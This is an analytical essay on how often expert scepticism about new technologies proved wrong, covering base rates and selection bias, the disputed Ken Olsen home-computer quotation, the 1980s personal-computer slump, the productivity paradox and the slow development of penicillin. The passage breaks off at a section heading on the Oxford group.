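# How often early scepticism about new technologies proved wrong, and what apparent boondoggles teach

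## What the question is and what would answer it

People who defend an unproven technology often reply to critics that experts were also wrong to dismiss the telephone and the personal computer. *A brief history of tech skepticism*, a strategy+business article about the metaverse (proposed immersive, always-on digital spaces), collects fourteen such dismissals, from an 1825 attack on steam locomotives to a 2006 remark about the iPhone. In the best known, Ken Olsen, a founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, supposedly said in 1977 that "there is no reason anyone would want a computer in their home." Defenders of AI use the same argument. *How to Argue With an AI Booster*, a guide by the AI critic Ed Zitron on Where's Your Ed At to the replies he keeps meeting, includes the heading "People Said Smartphones Wouldn't Be Big!"

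People draw three different conclusions from this history. The most modest is that experts can be wrong, so their doubts do not settle the matter, and one genuine example is enough to establish that. A bolder conclusion is that experts misjudge new technology so often that their doubts deserve no weight. The boldest is that their doubts count in the technology's favour. The metaverse article stays near the modest end, treating the past as a reason to be "somewhat sanguine" about new inventions. Defenders of alternative medicine go further with the same kind of material. *The Galileo Gambit* (2017), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence, describes how they compare themselves to Galileo and list famous experts whose predictions failed. The blogger warns that some of the experts' quotations may be urban legends.

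Carl Sagan gave the standard reply, which Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* traces to *Broca's Brain*: people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the clown." *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a post on a University of Richmond physics blog, disputes the history as well as the logic. It offers only one modern scientist who might fit the story, Alfred Wegener with his theory of continental drift, and notes that physicists took Einstein seriously almost at once. The astrophysicist Mario Livio told Scientific American that people who speak against the mainstream are usually wrong and rarely right.

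Sagan's point shows that ridicule doesn't count in an idea's favour. Livio's "most of the time" is an impression, not based on a count. The remaining question is how often technologies that informed people doubted go on to succeed, and whether they do so more or less often than new technologies in general.

### What a sceptic can be sceptical about

A sceptical verdict here means a judgement, recorded before the outcome was known, that a technology or project would fail or was not worth its cost. It must be recorded beforehand because of hindsight bias, the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. A doubter's own recollection, or an inventor's memoir of the opposition he overcame, is therefore weak evidence of what anyone thought at the time. The iPhone entry in the magazine's list does not fit this definition. David Pogue of the *New York Times*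 used to answer "Probably never" when people asked when Apple would bring out a phone, which was a wrong guess about the company's plans rather than a judgement that such a phone would fail.

Critics may call a publicly or corporately funded project a boondoggle if they judge it wasteful. An apparent boondoggle is one that later proved worth its cost. A project can work as designed and still not qualify, since a sound bridge may carry too little traffic to justify its price.

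Organisations that judge proposals have written down their possible grounds for rejecting them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, asks eight questions about every programme it considers. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* credits them to George Heilmeier, a former director. Shortridge (2024), a short text for a DARPA video, gives the full set, which includes what is new in the approach, who cares, what the risks are, how much it will cost and how long it will take. The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, whose analysts rated inventors' ideas for a fee, used a longer list of 37 questions. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, list 34 of them. Most of the possible objections belong to one of five kinds, which differ in what it takes to prove the sceptic wrong.

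The bluntest sceptical claim is that a technology cannot work. The Canadian analysts asked whether the technical solution was sound and complete, and they gave their lowest grade only to ideas with obvious technical flaws that they believed nobody could correct. The magazine's list includes an example of this claim, Einstein's 1932 remark that nothing indicated nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. A single working device refutes such a claim.

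A sceptic may instead expect a technology to cost too much. That prediction can be refuted only if it gives a price and a date, and sceptics often give neither. The *Literary Digest* of 1899, as the magazine quotes it, called the horseless carriage a luxury for the wealthy, expected its price to fall, and said it would never come into as common use as the bicycle. The first claim was fair for 1899 and the second came true, but people remember the passage for its claim about the bicycle.

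In many of the magazine's entries, a sceptic predicts that nobody will want a technology, as Edison did with alternating current, a film executive with talking pictures and Olsen with home computers. Often the sceptic has a substitute in mind. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, said in 1878 that Americans needed the telephone but Britain did not, because it had plenty of messenger boys. The Canadian analysts typically gave their second-lowest grade to ideas that resembled products already on sale. Sales show whether such a judgement was right, once someone has specified the market and period it covers.

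"It is too early" is a different kind of objection, because a later success does not refute it and may even confirm it. None of the fourteen entries is of this kind, though the article includes a good example. The ancient Greeks had a steam device, the aeolipile, some 1,700 years before Thomas Newcomen built an engine useful for industrial work, so anyone in antiquity who declined to invest in steam was right. The Canadian analysts tested for this by asking how much research and development remained.

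Last, a sceptic can accept that a project will work, at a tolerable price, for people who want it, and still argue that the money would be better spent elsewhere. Biologists raised this objection to the Human Genome Project. The Canadian version was whether an idea would be more profitable than other investments. A project's success alone cannot refute the objection, because the comparison is with projects that nobody funded.

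Critics mix these kinds of claim in one paragraph, so the fair procedure is to split a sceptical verdict into separate testable claims and judge each one. The reasons need their own score. The programmer Dan Luu observes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that a forecaster can have a poor record despite quite reasonable reasons, or be right every time for reasons that are all wrong. A forecaster who was right by luck is a bad guide to the next case.

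### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Once each case has a score, it falls into one of four boxes.

| | It succeeded | It failed |
|---|---|---|
| People doubted it | Missed success | The doubters were right |
| People backed it | The backers were right | False hope |

A missed success is something people doubted or rejected that then succeeded, and a false hope is something they backed or praised that then failed.

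The doubted share of successes, taken from the left-hand column, is the fraction of successes that people had doubted. The success rate of the doubted, taken from the top row, is the fraction of doubted things that succeeded. People confuse the two because both have the missed successes as the numerator, but the denominators differ. For the same reason, nearly every professional footballer played as a child, but hardly any child who plays turns professional.

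Someone facing a new proposal knows that people doubt it but not whether it will succeed. They need the success rate of doubted proposals, which is the left-hand box's share of the top row. A list of famous dismissals comes entirely from that box, the missed successes. However long the list grows, it doesn't show how many doubted proposals failed and belong in the box beside it. It also doesn't show what share of successes were doubted, because it leaves out the successes that people welcomed from the start.

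The success rate of doubted ideas should be compared with the base rate, the fraction of all cases of a kind that succeed. If experts doubt eventual successes and failures equally often, the two rates are the same and their doubt carries no information. If they doubt eventual failures more often, the success rate of the doubted falls below the base rate, and the doubt is worth heeding even if the same experts missed most of the famous inventions. Only if they doubt eventual successes more often does the rate rise above the base rate, and only then is the alternative healer right to treat scorn as a good sign. To tell which is the case, we need to know how often people doubted the things that failed, which the lists never include.

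A better version of the history lesson argues for the first of those possibilities, that doubt falls on everything alike. The metaverse article compares Plato's account of the complaint that writing would make people forgetful with a 2008 *Atlantic* headline asking whether Google was making us stupid. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten explains the logic of a similar comparison, between Plato's complaints about the young and modern ones. If nobody can tell them apart, the young have probably not been getting worse. Applied to technology, the argument is that people raise the same worries about everything new, good or bad, so the worries don't help us judge any of it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is about failures as much as successes, so a list of successes cannot support it.

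Even skilled experts can neglect the base rate. The Canadian analysts compared each idea with a few similar ones from a library of past reviews, and until 1997 nobody had shown them what fraction of all the ideas reached the market. Åstebro and Koehler found that the analysts ranked ideas well but still overrated the chances of success.

Their study also shows that an honest count requires a complete sample, meaning a set of cases fixed before the outcomes were known, with failures included. The centre had graded every idea on file, from a recommendation to develop it down to a strong recommendation to stop, before its commercial outcome was known. The researchers then telephoned a random selection of past clients and asked whether they had ever started to sell the invention. Any sales revenue counted as success. Åstebro and Koehler call that necessary but not sufficient for financial success,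 and a stricter definition would have lowered every success rate.

A harder problem is that a verdict can help make itself true, because an inventor whom experts tell to stop may stop. Åstebro and Koehler concluded from a separate analysis that the quality of the idea mostly determined what inventors did, and that the advice itself had only a small effect. This finding does not extend to public projects. If critics persuade a legislature to cancel one, nobody finds out whether they were wrong, and the project is counted as a failure or left out of the record.

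### Why "transformative" comes afterwards

Nobody can tell early on whether a technology will be transformative. This undermines an argument that defenders sometimes make, that even if most doubted ideas deserve their doubters, transformative technologies always meet resistance, and this one is transformative. The roboticist Rodney Brooks retells the history of steam power in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, an essay of November 2026. Steam was first used at scale in 1712 to pump water out of coal mines, which Brooks calls a pretty boring task. More than fifty years passed before a far more efficient engine let factories move away from fast-flowing rivers, and steam crossed oceans profitably only around 1838. Nobody looking at the mine pump could have known it belonged among world-changing machines, because these later uses had not yet happened.

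People call technologies "transformative" when they have succeeded on a large scale, so by definition none of them flopped. Studying how people received transformative inventions therefore means selecting on the outcome, or choosing cases because of how they turned out. Before the outcome is known, "transformative" is a forecast, and usually the one the sceptic disputes. Brooks thinks heavy promotion regularly persuades people that a technology has just changed the world for ever, when it rarely has.

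### The order of work

Testing the "they said that about the personal computer too" argument takes six steps, each depending on the one before it.

1. Recover the record. Find what contemporaries actually wrote, with dates and context, and separate doubt from mere neglect. Penicillin is a case where the two are easy to mix up.
2. Score the claims one at a time, including the ones that came true inside a verdict that went wrong overall.
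3. Add the failures. For each celebrated success, look for comparable projects that drew the same objections and then collapsed as the sceptics had expected.
4. Correct for selection. Failures that somebody gathers by hand are still the memorable ones, and most dead projects leave little trace. Complete samples of inventions, scientific papers or start-ups get round this, at the price of covering humbler cases than the steam engine.
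5. Compute the rates: the base rate and the success rate of the doubted, with the doubted share of successes beside them for comparison.
6. Decide. The odds do not settle this alone. DARPA presents its eight questions as a way to judge which risks are worth taking, on the principle that big rewards require big risks, and a funder who accepts that principle can agree with the sceptics that a project will probably fail and still pay for it.

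## Finding out what was said: the personal computer

Ken Olsen's remark about home computers is a good one to check, because several people have tried to trace it and have published what they found. Olsen built Digital Equipment Corporation on minicomputers, which a single laboratory could afford, when most firms sold room-sized mainframes. Rifkin (2011), in *Ken Olsen, Founder of DEC, Dies at 84*, writes that Digital was once the world's second-largest computer company and that *Fortune* called Olsen America's most successful entrepreneur in 1986. If someone in his position saw no use for a computer at home, then informed people could badly misjudge the technology.

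### Three printings, one witness

People usually say that Olsen made the remark at a World Future Society convention in Boston in 1977, and often that *Time* magazine quoted it that year. In *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Shapiro (2016) reported finding no record of it from around 1977, in *Time* or elsewhere.

Garson O'Toole (2016), who runs the website Quote Investigator, replied in the same thread. *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of experts' mistakes by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, had popularised the line: "There is no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home." Its footnote cites a 1982 interview with David Ahl, a former Digital employee, so Cerf and Navasky were relying on his five-year-old memory rather than a document from 1977.

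Ahl told a similar story to two other sets of writers. *Fire in the Valley* (1984), a history of the personal computer by Freiberger and Swaine, places Olsen's remark at a meeting of Digital's operations committee, where Ahl was proposing a small computer. A profile of Ahl in the November 1984 issue of *Creative Computing*, a magazine he had founded, gives a date for that meeting.

| Printed in | Where Olsen supposedly spoke | What he saw no reason for |
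|---|---|---|
| *The Experts Speak*, 1984 | World Future Society convention, Boston, 1977 | An individual having a computer "in their home" |
| *Fire in the Valley*, 1984 | Digital's operations committee, no date | Anyone wanting a home computer |
| Creative Computing, 1984 | Digital's operations committee, 17 May 1974 | Anyone wanting "a computer of his own" |

Ahl was the source for all three publications that year, so they don't independently corroborate the remark. They differ on the year, the place and what Olsen rejected. The last difference matters because a doctor could want his own computer for his practice but not one at home. Olsen may have said something like this twice, or a remark from a closed meeting may have been misreported as public, through Ahl's memory or in publication. Ahl was hardly a neutral witness, since Olsen had stopped his project and Ahl had gone on to make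 his living from the machines Olsen doubted.

Olsen explained the remark in January 2000 to Edgar Schein, a management scholar who had long advised Digital. O'Toole quotes the passage from Schein's 2003 book, which also places the original remark in a 1977 *Time* article. Olsen called the usual reading ridiculous. He said he had kept computers at home almost from the start, and that his wife played Scrabble on them and his son used them to connect to machines at MIT. He said he had been mocking the idea of a computer that ran the household, where anyone who took food from the refrigerator at night would have to report it or disrupt the planned meals. Snopes, the fact-checking site, adopted this explanation in 2004 and labelled the quotation a legend, while accepting that Olsen had "reportedly" spoken the words.

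His explanation fits the period. The Computer History Museum describes a computer that the engineer Jim Sutherland had at home in 1965, when most people would have found the idea far-fetched. But Olsen was defending himself more than twenty years later, long after the joke had become attached to his name, so his account deserves the same caution as Ahl's.

An interview Olsen gave before Schein asked him is better evidence of what he believed. In the National Museum of American History's *Ken Olsen Interview*, recorded in September 1988, he described timesharing, in which many people at separate terminals use one computer and each "thinks he has a computer to himself." He said those terminals had let people do what they later did with personal computers. Ahl had given the same explanation in 1984, saying "in all fairness" that Olsen thought anyone with access to a powerful timesharing system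 didn't need a machine of his own. The two men had opposite interests, so the explanation they shared is probably right. Olsen doubted that a person needed a *separate* computer, because a terminal on a shared one would do the same work. It remains unproved that he ever told an audience in Boston that nobody needed a computer at home.

The quotation continues to circulate despite this. TechRadar's *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer*, a "quote of the day" article, still places it at the 1977 convention. The Centre for Computing History's *There is no reason anyone would want a computer in their home* uses the smoother wording also found in the strategy+business list.

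### What Digital turned down

The decision behind the quotation is better documented than the quotation itself. Ahl's group had two prototypes. One was a PDP-8, Digital's cheapest minicomputer, built into the base of a display terminal. The other was meant to fit in a deep attaché case, but its small disk drive never worked reliably. Ahl wanted to sell the machines to schools, through upmarket retailers such as Hammacher Schlemmer, and as kits through the electronics firm Heath. He recalled that the engineers loved the plan, while the salespeople feared it would disrupt Digital's normal sales. Olsen's doubts settled the matter. Freiberger and Swaine add that the committee never formally rejected the proposal, but Ahl knew it would fail without Olsen, and he left the company in July 1974.

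This was a defensible decision about those machines. In the early 1970s a single-user Digital system for a school cost more than $10,000, not including storage. Freiberger and Swaine say that Ahl's machine would have been too expensive for most households, and that Digital was in no position to support individual customers who had no engineers of their own. But as a view of where computers were heading, the decision was out of date within months. The January 1975 issue of *Popular Electronics* offered the Altair 8800, a kit built around Intel's new 8080 microprocessor, for $397.

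Creative Computing's profile of Ahl claims that a Digital machine in 1974 would probably have dominated the industry. Nobody can test that, but Digital released several personal computers in 1982, including the Rainbow, and they sold poorly.

Olsen went further in 1983, in a remark printed at the time. He told *Business Week* that "the personal computer will fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files and to have more than one person on a system. O'Toole found the passage in a Google Books snippet and warned in 2016 that he had not yet checked it on paper. Stephen Goranson (2016) found another snippet, from the trade magazine *Infosystems* in 1982, in which Olsen remarks that home computers are sitting unused in closets. Both quotations need caution, since a snippet can carry the wrong date and leaves out the surrounding argument.

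If the *Business Week* text is accurate, it is a better example of a mistaken expert than the famous line, because it includes Olsen's reasoning and a prediction that can be checked against what happened. Olsen was right that office workers wanted to share files. He concluded that they would buy minicomputers, but they bought personal computers and wired them together. His company, Digital, did not suffer at once. In the 1988 interview he estimated that it had doubled in size twice in six years. It declined afterwards, and Compaq, a maker of personal computers, bought it in 1998.

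### Two more that don't check out

Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that the world had a market for "maybe five computers." Nobody has found the remark in any record from that year. The most likely origin is a speech by his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told IBM's shareholders in 1953 that the company had shown plans for one model, the 701, to potential customers. IBM had expected five orders and received eighteen. If so, a remark about expected orders from one sales trip was later retold as a forecast of world demand for computers.

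An internal Western Union memo of 1876 supposedly dismissed the telephone as "inherently of no value to us," but nobody has produced the memo. It also fits poorly with what the company did. Western Union soon entered the telephone business with designs by Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray, and left only after settling a patent suit with the Bell company in 1879.

*Comments from the Past*, a list on a university website, prints the Watson and Olsen lines, spelling the name "Olson" as *The Experts Speak* did. It also includes a third doubtful line, in which Bill Gates says that 640K of memory is enough for anyone. Gates has denied saying it. A similar remark by an enthusiast is better documented. Ahl recalled in *Creative Computing* that at a trade fair in April 1977 he asked Mike Markkula, Apple's main investor, about memory, and that Markkula called 4K "more than adequate."

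### Refusals inside the companies

Much of the documented doubt about personal computers came from firms deciding whether to build one. Ahl wrote that people occasionally suggested that minicomputer makers sell to individuals, but that these proposals "generally fell on deaf ears." The most famous case is Hewlett-Packard, where Steve Wozniak worked when he designed the Apple I. Wozniak has often said, in interviews and in his memoir *iWoz*, published thirty years later, that the company turned the design down five times. There is no reason to doubt that he offered it, but his account of the managers' reasons is less reliable, because it is an inventor's recollection.

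Hewlett-Packard refused a hobbyist's circuit board, not personal computers in general. The Apple I had no keyboard, power supply or case. According to Creative Computing, a shop owner ordered fifty, and Steve Jobs sold about 150 more in the next few months, at $666 each. Hewlett-Packard sold calculators and instruments to engineers and already made a desktop machine that ran the programming language Basic. In 1980 it brought out a small personal computer, the HP-85.

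IBM hesitated for a different reason. Carroll's *Big Blues* opens with a meeting of IBM's top executives just before the Fourth of July weekend in 1980, where the chairman heard yet again why IBM couldn't build a personal computer. Apple and others had already been embarrassing IBM, so the executives were explaining their own company's limitations, not predicting that nobody would buy a personal computer. IBM announced its PC thirteen months later.

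In firms that might buy personal computers, the obstacle was often the data-processing department, which ran the mainframe. A chapter in *Managing Microcomputers* (National Academies Press) describes the power these departments held over anyone seeking approval for an office PC. Their opposition was a struggle over control, and most of it left no forecast that could be checked for accuracy.

### The slump of 1983 to 1985

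From 1983 to 1985, people who called the home computer a fad had good evidence. Sales had been doubling each year. *The Computer Moves In* (Friedrich, 1983), the article in which *Time* named the computer "Man of the Year," reported sales of 724,000 machines in 1980 and 1.4 million in 1981, and a projected 2.8 million in 1982. Then a price war broke out. Texas Instruments lost $119 million in the second quarter of 1983 and abandoned home computers in October. Warner's Atari division lost more than $500 million that year, much of it on video games. Osborne, which had made a popular portable, went bankrupt in September. Timex left the market in 1984, Coleco dropped its Adam computer in January 1985, and IBM ended production of the PCjr, its home model, the same year. Apple reported its first quarterly loss in mid-1985 and laid off about a fifth of its staff.

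An enthusiast writing in Creative Computing's tenth-anniversary issue conceded that the entertainment computer had been partly a fad, "which by and large has passed," though he expected a better generation of machines soon. In the same issue, Ahl listed eight computers on sale at the end of 1975 and observed that most of their makers had disappeared.

Households had reasons to hesitate about buying a computer. In 1975 an Altair kit able to run Basic cost about $1,900 once the buyer had added a terminal and a cassette recorder, and owners typed in most of their software themselves. In 1983 Friedrich reported estimates that more than half of home computers were used mainly for games. The US Census Bureau first asked about computers in 1984 and found that only about half of the adults who lived with one used it, so Olsen's remark about closets was exaggerated but had some basis.

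The share of American households with a computer, by the Bureau's count, rose like this:

| Year | 1984 | 1989 | 1993 | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with a computer | 8.2% | 15.0% | 22.8% | 36.6% | 51.0% | 61.8% |

It took 25 years after the Altair for half of American homes to have a computer. Ownership rose fastest in the late 1990s, when people were also connecting to the internet, which 41.5% of households could reach from home by 2000. Online services eventually helped bring computers into most homes, but they had been on sale much earlier, at prices few families would pay. In 1983, Friedrich counted 1,450 databases that a computer owner could dial into, for fees ranging from under $10 to $300 an hour.

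Portable computers went through a smaller version of the same cycle. In December 1985 Erik Sandberg-Diment, the *New York Times* columnist on business computing, asked what had happened to the laptop. Two years earlier, on the flight to a big trade show, every second or third passenger had seemed to have one open, and now he saw none. He blamed this partly on missing features and partly on an illusion about how much people wanted to carry a computer around. He predicted that laptops would remain in specialised niches, however cheap they became and however good their software. This was a fair description of the market in 1985 but a wrong forecast, and falling prices don't excuse the error because he had allowed for them. By the end of 2008, laptops were outselling desktops worldwide.

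### The productivity paradox

Another doubt was whether the computers already sold were raising productivity. The economist Robert Solow, reviewing a book on manufacturing in the *New York Times* in July 1987, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was pointing out that output per hour had grown more slowly during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution. In the United States it had grown by an average of about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, and by roughly half that since.

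Friedrich had cited a study in which the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton said that office professionals could save about 15% of their time with equipment already on the market. In his magazine's poll, 67% of respondents expected computers to raise production and living standards. By 1987 companies had bought the machines, but economists could not find the expected gains.

Economists proposed several explanations, which differ on whether the sceptics were right. The first was that computers were still too small a share of capital to matter much. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve calculated in 1994 that they made up only about 2% of the capital stock, so even very high returns on them could not raise national productivity growth much. The second was that the gains would take time. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that electric motors had followed the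 same course. They supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost twenty years after the first power stations opened, and the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, once owners had redesigned their factories around them. The third was that statisticians struggle to measure output in industries such as banking and health care. If that fully explained the puzzle, the gains had existed all along and the statistics had missed them. The fourth was that much computer spending may only have helped firms take business from each other.

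American productivity growth rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. Oliner and Sichel estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s, which supports the explanations based on small share and delay. Growth then slowed again, and economists still disagree about how large and lasting the computer's contribution was. Solow's sentence was accurate in 1987, but the gains that appeared within about a decade disproved the reading that computers would never raise productivity. They also came too late to bear out promises to managers of a quick return.

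### What the enthusiasts expected

Friedrich's article is a good source for the many forecasts enthusiasts made at the height of the boom because it predates the slump. Nearly 80% of Americans in its poll expected home computers to become as common as television sets or dishwashers in the fairly near future. Computers became as common as dishwashers around 2000, when each was in about half of households and televisions were in nearly all.

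Friedrich also reported that electronic messages could eventually make paper obsolete in offices, and that wall-sized video screens would remove the need to travel to meetings. American offices used more paper at the end of the century than when he wrote. The futurist Alvin Toffler imagined an "electronic cottage" where families would live, work and learn around the computer, and a bank vice-president told the magazine that this was a matter of "when—not if." Control Data, a computer company, had already let about fifty employees work from elsewhere, and some felt so isolated that it began asking them in for a weekly lunch. The census found 2.3% of American workers working at home in 1980 and 3.3% in 2000. The share reached 17.9% in 2021, about forty years after these predictions, when the pandemic kept many people out of their offices.

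The highest estimates Friedrich found for personal computers in use by the end of the century were around 80 million, but the United States had about 160 million in 2000, by the International Telecommunication Union's estimate. People bought more computers than the enthusiasts had expected, but computers changed where and how people worked more slowly than the enthusiasts had predicted.

### Which doubts held up

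The table shows claim-by-claim scores for the main doubts, with separate columns for the machines on sale at the time and for later ones.

| The doubt | Machines then on sale | Later machines |
|---|---|---|
| Olsen, 1974: a shared computer will serve a person as well as his own | Reasonable, at $10,000 for a single-user system | Wrong within a few years |
| Olsen, 1982: home computers sit unused | Partly right | Wrong by the late 1990s |
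| Olsen, 1983: PCs will fail in business | Right about the need to share files, wrong about sales | Wrong |
| Various, 1983–85: the home computer is a fad | Right about many models and their makers | Wrong, after a slow decade |
| Sandberg-Diment, 1985: laptops will stay in niches | Right | Wrong |
| Solow, 1987: no gain in the productivity figures | Right | He made no forecast |

The doubters were mostly right about existing products, but wrong when they extended their doubts to products that nobody had made yet. Only some of them did this. Sandberg-Diment did so explicitly, and Olsen did in 1983. In other cases, later readers have attributed the broader claim to them by quoting their doubts about the "computer" without the date and the price. People who compile lists of bad predictions treat both kinds of doubt as the same mistake, but a buyer who waited in 1983 lost little, while a manufacturer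 who concluded from the same evidence that there would never be a market lost a great deal.

Few people seem to have claimed in public that personal computers had no future. The editor of *Popular Electronics* announced the home computer age in the issue that launched the Altair, although one of his superiors asked him why he was covering computers when no computer company advertised in the magazine. *Creative Computing* counted two firms in the field at the start of 1975, 27 at the end of that year and more than 100 by the end of 1976. The industry's main conference gave personal computing a day of sessions in 1976, and within five years that part of the programme was as large as the rest. By the end of 1982 a large majority of the public expected personal computers to succeed.

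This evidence is only suggestive, and a proper count would classify every article about home computers in a fixed set of newspapers over those years. But on the evidence available, the personal computer is a weak example of a technology that experts scorned. Several large companies declined to build one and a few executives and columnists made forecasts that proved wrong, but much of the press was enthusiastic, sometimes too enthusiastic.

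### Checking a quotation

1. Find the earliest printing, and see how many years separate it from the supposed event. For Olsen's line, the book that made it famous came seven years after the supposed speech.
2. Ask who supplied it. Count witnesses, because ten articles that copy one book add nothing.
3. Compare the versions. If the place, the year or the object changes from one to the next, treat the exact wording as unreliable.
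4. Read the sentences around it and find out which product the speaker had in mind, and at what price.
5. Check what the speaker did. Products launched, contracts signed and money spent are harder to misquote than remarks.
6. Look for the speaker's own explanation, and allow for hindsight and self-interest in it as you would with the accuser's.
7. Record what you have not verified. O'Toole marks each citation as checked on paper, checked on microfilm or seen only as a snippet, so the next person knows where to start.

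## Telling doubt from neglect and from difficulty: penicillin

Penicillin enters the argument through a story, not a remark like Ken Olsen's about home computers. Goldsworthy and McFarlane (2002), in *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin*, retell it as children used to learn it. Alexander Fleming saw at once what his mould could do, struggled for years against "a resistant medical establishment," and finally directed Howard Florey and Ernst Chain as they turned it into a drug. Goldsworthy and McFarlane call this a myth, but the delay was real. Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed the mould in 1928, and nobody showed that its product could save an infected animal until 1940.

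Doubt, neglect, technical obstacles and lack of resources can each hold up a good idea, and each leaves different evidence. Doubt means that somebody considered the idea and judged against it. Neglect means that people who could have taken it up never examined it, or moved on without reaching a verdict. When the obstacle was technical, people tried and failed. When money was lacking, or the staff and equipment it normally buys, people were willing but could not proceed. Only doubt counts as a sceptical verdict. A discovery that everyone ignored was neither doubted nor backed, so counting it as doubted exaggerates how often sceptics have been wrong.

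### What Fleming thought he had

In the usual account, Fleming came back from holiday on 3 September 1928, found a mould on a plate of staphylococci, bacteria that infect wounds, and saw that the bacteria around it had dissolved. Blake points out in *The Penicillin Myth* that Fleming's first notebook entry on the mould dates from 30 October and describes a planned experiment. Ronald Hare, who worked in the same department, had nothing to gain by admitting neglect, but he recalled that he and his colleagues glanced at the plate, took it for another of the wonders Fleming was always finding, and forgot about it.

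Fleming grew the mould in meat broth, filtered it, and called the filtrate "penicillin". Fleming (1929), in *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium*, reported that a good sample stopped staphylococci growing even when he diluted it 800 times, and that a large dose in a rabbit's vein did no more harm than plain broth. In his summary, he suggested that penicillin "may be an efficient antiseptic for application to, or injection into," infected areas, and he wrote that experiments on treatment were in progress. This contradicts the University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution*, a business-history case study, which states that he did not foresee the medical implications. Still, he gave more space to a laboratory use. Using throat swabs from 25 nurses, he showed that penicillin killed off the common bacteria and left *B. influenzae*, a microbe that bacteriologists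 found hard to isolate.

He also tried the filtrate on patients. *C.G. Paine and the Earliest Surviving Clinical Records of Penicillin Therapy* (Wainwright and Swan, 1986) lists an unsuccessful attempt in January 1929 to treat his assistant's infected sinus. That May he told a meeting at the Royal Society of Medicine about a woman whose ulcers had lasted more than two months but began to heal within four days.

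The purpose of that meeting helps explain why Fleming made so little of the case. *Besredka's "Antivirus" in Relation to Fleming's Initial Views* (Wainwright, 1990) describes how doctors were then treating wounds with "antivirus," a filtered broth in which bacteria had grown. They reported hundreds of cures, but the treatment is now forgotten. Fleming was at the meeting to criticise it. "Favourable clinical reports can easily be obtained for almost any method of treatment," he said, and the same objection applied to his own ulcer patient.

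The clearest early sceptical verdict on penicillin came from its discoverer, Alexander Fleming. By 1931 he thought less of it. He wrote that it probably did not kill bacteria directly in a wound, was troublesome to make, and kept its strength for only a few weeks. The same year he dismissed the idea of a universal germicide that would work in the bloodstream. According to Wainwright, Fleming's experiments had convinced him that the blood would quickly inactivate penicillin and that even the pure substance would be of limited use.

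Some recollections suggest otherwise. Fleming supposedly told a colleague in 1935 that he had something much better than the newest antibacterial drug but could not find a chemist to isolate it, and a former student insisted that Fleming had always seen penicillin's wider potential. People told these stories after penicillin had succeeded, so his printed statements are better evidence of what he thought in 1931, though he may have changed his mind again by 1935.

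### Why it was hard to extract

The broth was mostly water and meat extract with a trace of penicillin in it. To treat an infection deep in the body, a doctor would have to inject a concentrated form, and most methods of concentration destroyed penicillin. Fleming found that boiling it for an hour in alkaline fluid cut its power to less than a quarter, and that the filtered broth lost most of its strength in 10 to 14 days at room temperature. The mould's production peaked after about a week and then fell, and American researchers later found that a culture could stop making penicillin altogether. The standard test of strength also gave results that varied from day to day, so a chemist could not easily tell whether a poor result came from a bad method or a weak batch.

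Fleming's colleagues made some progress in purifying penicillin. One of them, Ridley, evaporated the filtrate at low temperature to a sticky mass and extracted the active substance with alcohol. The biochemist Harold Raistrick and his group tried to isolate it in the early 1930s and failed. In 1934 Lewis Holt purified penicillin by moving it from one solvent to another, the principle that later worked at Oxford. Wainwright thinks Fleming, who knew little chemistry, did not appreciate what Holt had done. So the obstacle was technical, but neglect helped to prolong it.

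### Eight patients in Sheffield

Cecil Paine, a young pathologist at the Sheffield Royal Infirmary, had studied under Fleming and wrote to him for a sample of the mould. In late 1930 and early 1931 he treated eight patients with the crude filtrate. Three had infected beards and did not improve. Five had eye infections, and four of them recovered: three newborn babies and a miner with a fragment of stone in his eye. Wainwright and Swan found the hospital notes on two of the babies. One had spent three months in hospital with discharging eyes before a doctor started "pinicillin" on 25 November 1930. A week later both eyes were clean. These are the earliest penicillin cures with known records from the time.

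Paine never published the cures. He changed jobs in 1931 and turned to puerperal fever, an infection that killed women after childbirth. He had also found the broth frustratingly variable. Neither the eye surgeon nor the dermatologist who had worked with him mentioned penicillin at professional meetings where they could have. Paine told Florey about the cures, probably in 1932 when Florey became professor of pathology in Sheffield, but Florey took no obvious notice.

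Wainwright and Swan doubt that a good journal would have accepted as few cases as Paine had. But crude penicillin could do more than he achieved with it. They cite M. A. Cooke, a doctor in Bradford who reported in 1945 on 14 patients with the same beard infection. He sprayed them daily with crude extract for six weeks. Six were cured, six more recovered after relapses, and the other two improved. Cooke may have had stronger cultures, and he certainly had a better reason to persist, because by then he knew that penicillin worked.

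### The sulfa drugs

In 1935 the German company Bayer released Prontosil, the first of the sulfa drugs, which are synthetic chemicals that stop bacteria multiplying. By 1937 doctors were using it routinely against pneumonia and meningitis. In Germany, at least, competition from sulfa drugs may have pushed penicillin aside. Short (2021), in *Antibacterial Warfare*, names the country's long commitment to them as a leading reason it was slow to develop penicillin.

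In Britain the sulfa drugs did more to help. Most doctors had believed that any chemical strong enough to kill bacteria inside the body would also poison the patient. One researcher wrote around 1930 that injection might fail whatever the laboratory tests showed. Prontosil refuted the doctors' belief, and *The Discovery of Penicillin*, a medical history of the drug, credits the sulfa drugs with ending this cynicism and starting the search for other drugs. But the sulfa drugs had toxic side effects, did not work in pus, and failed against staphylococci, which Goldsworthy and McFarlane note was one reason penicillin interested Florey.

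### What the Oxford group changed

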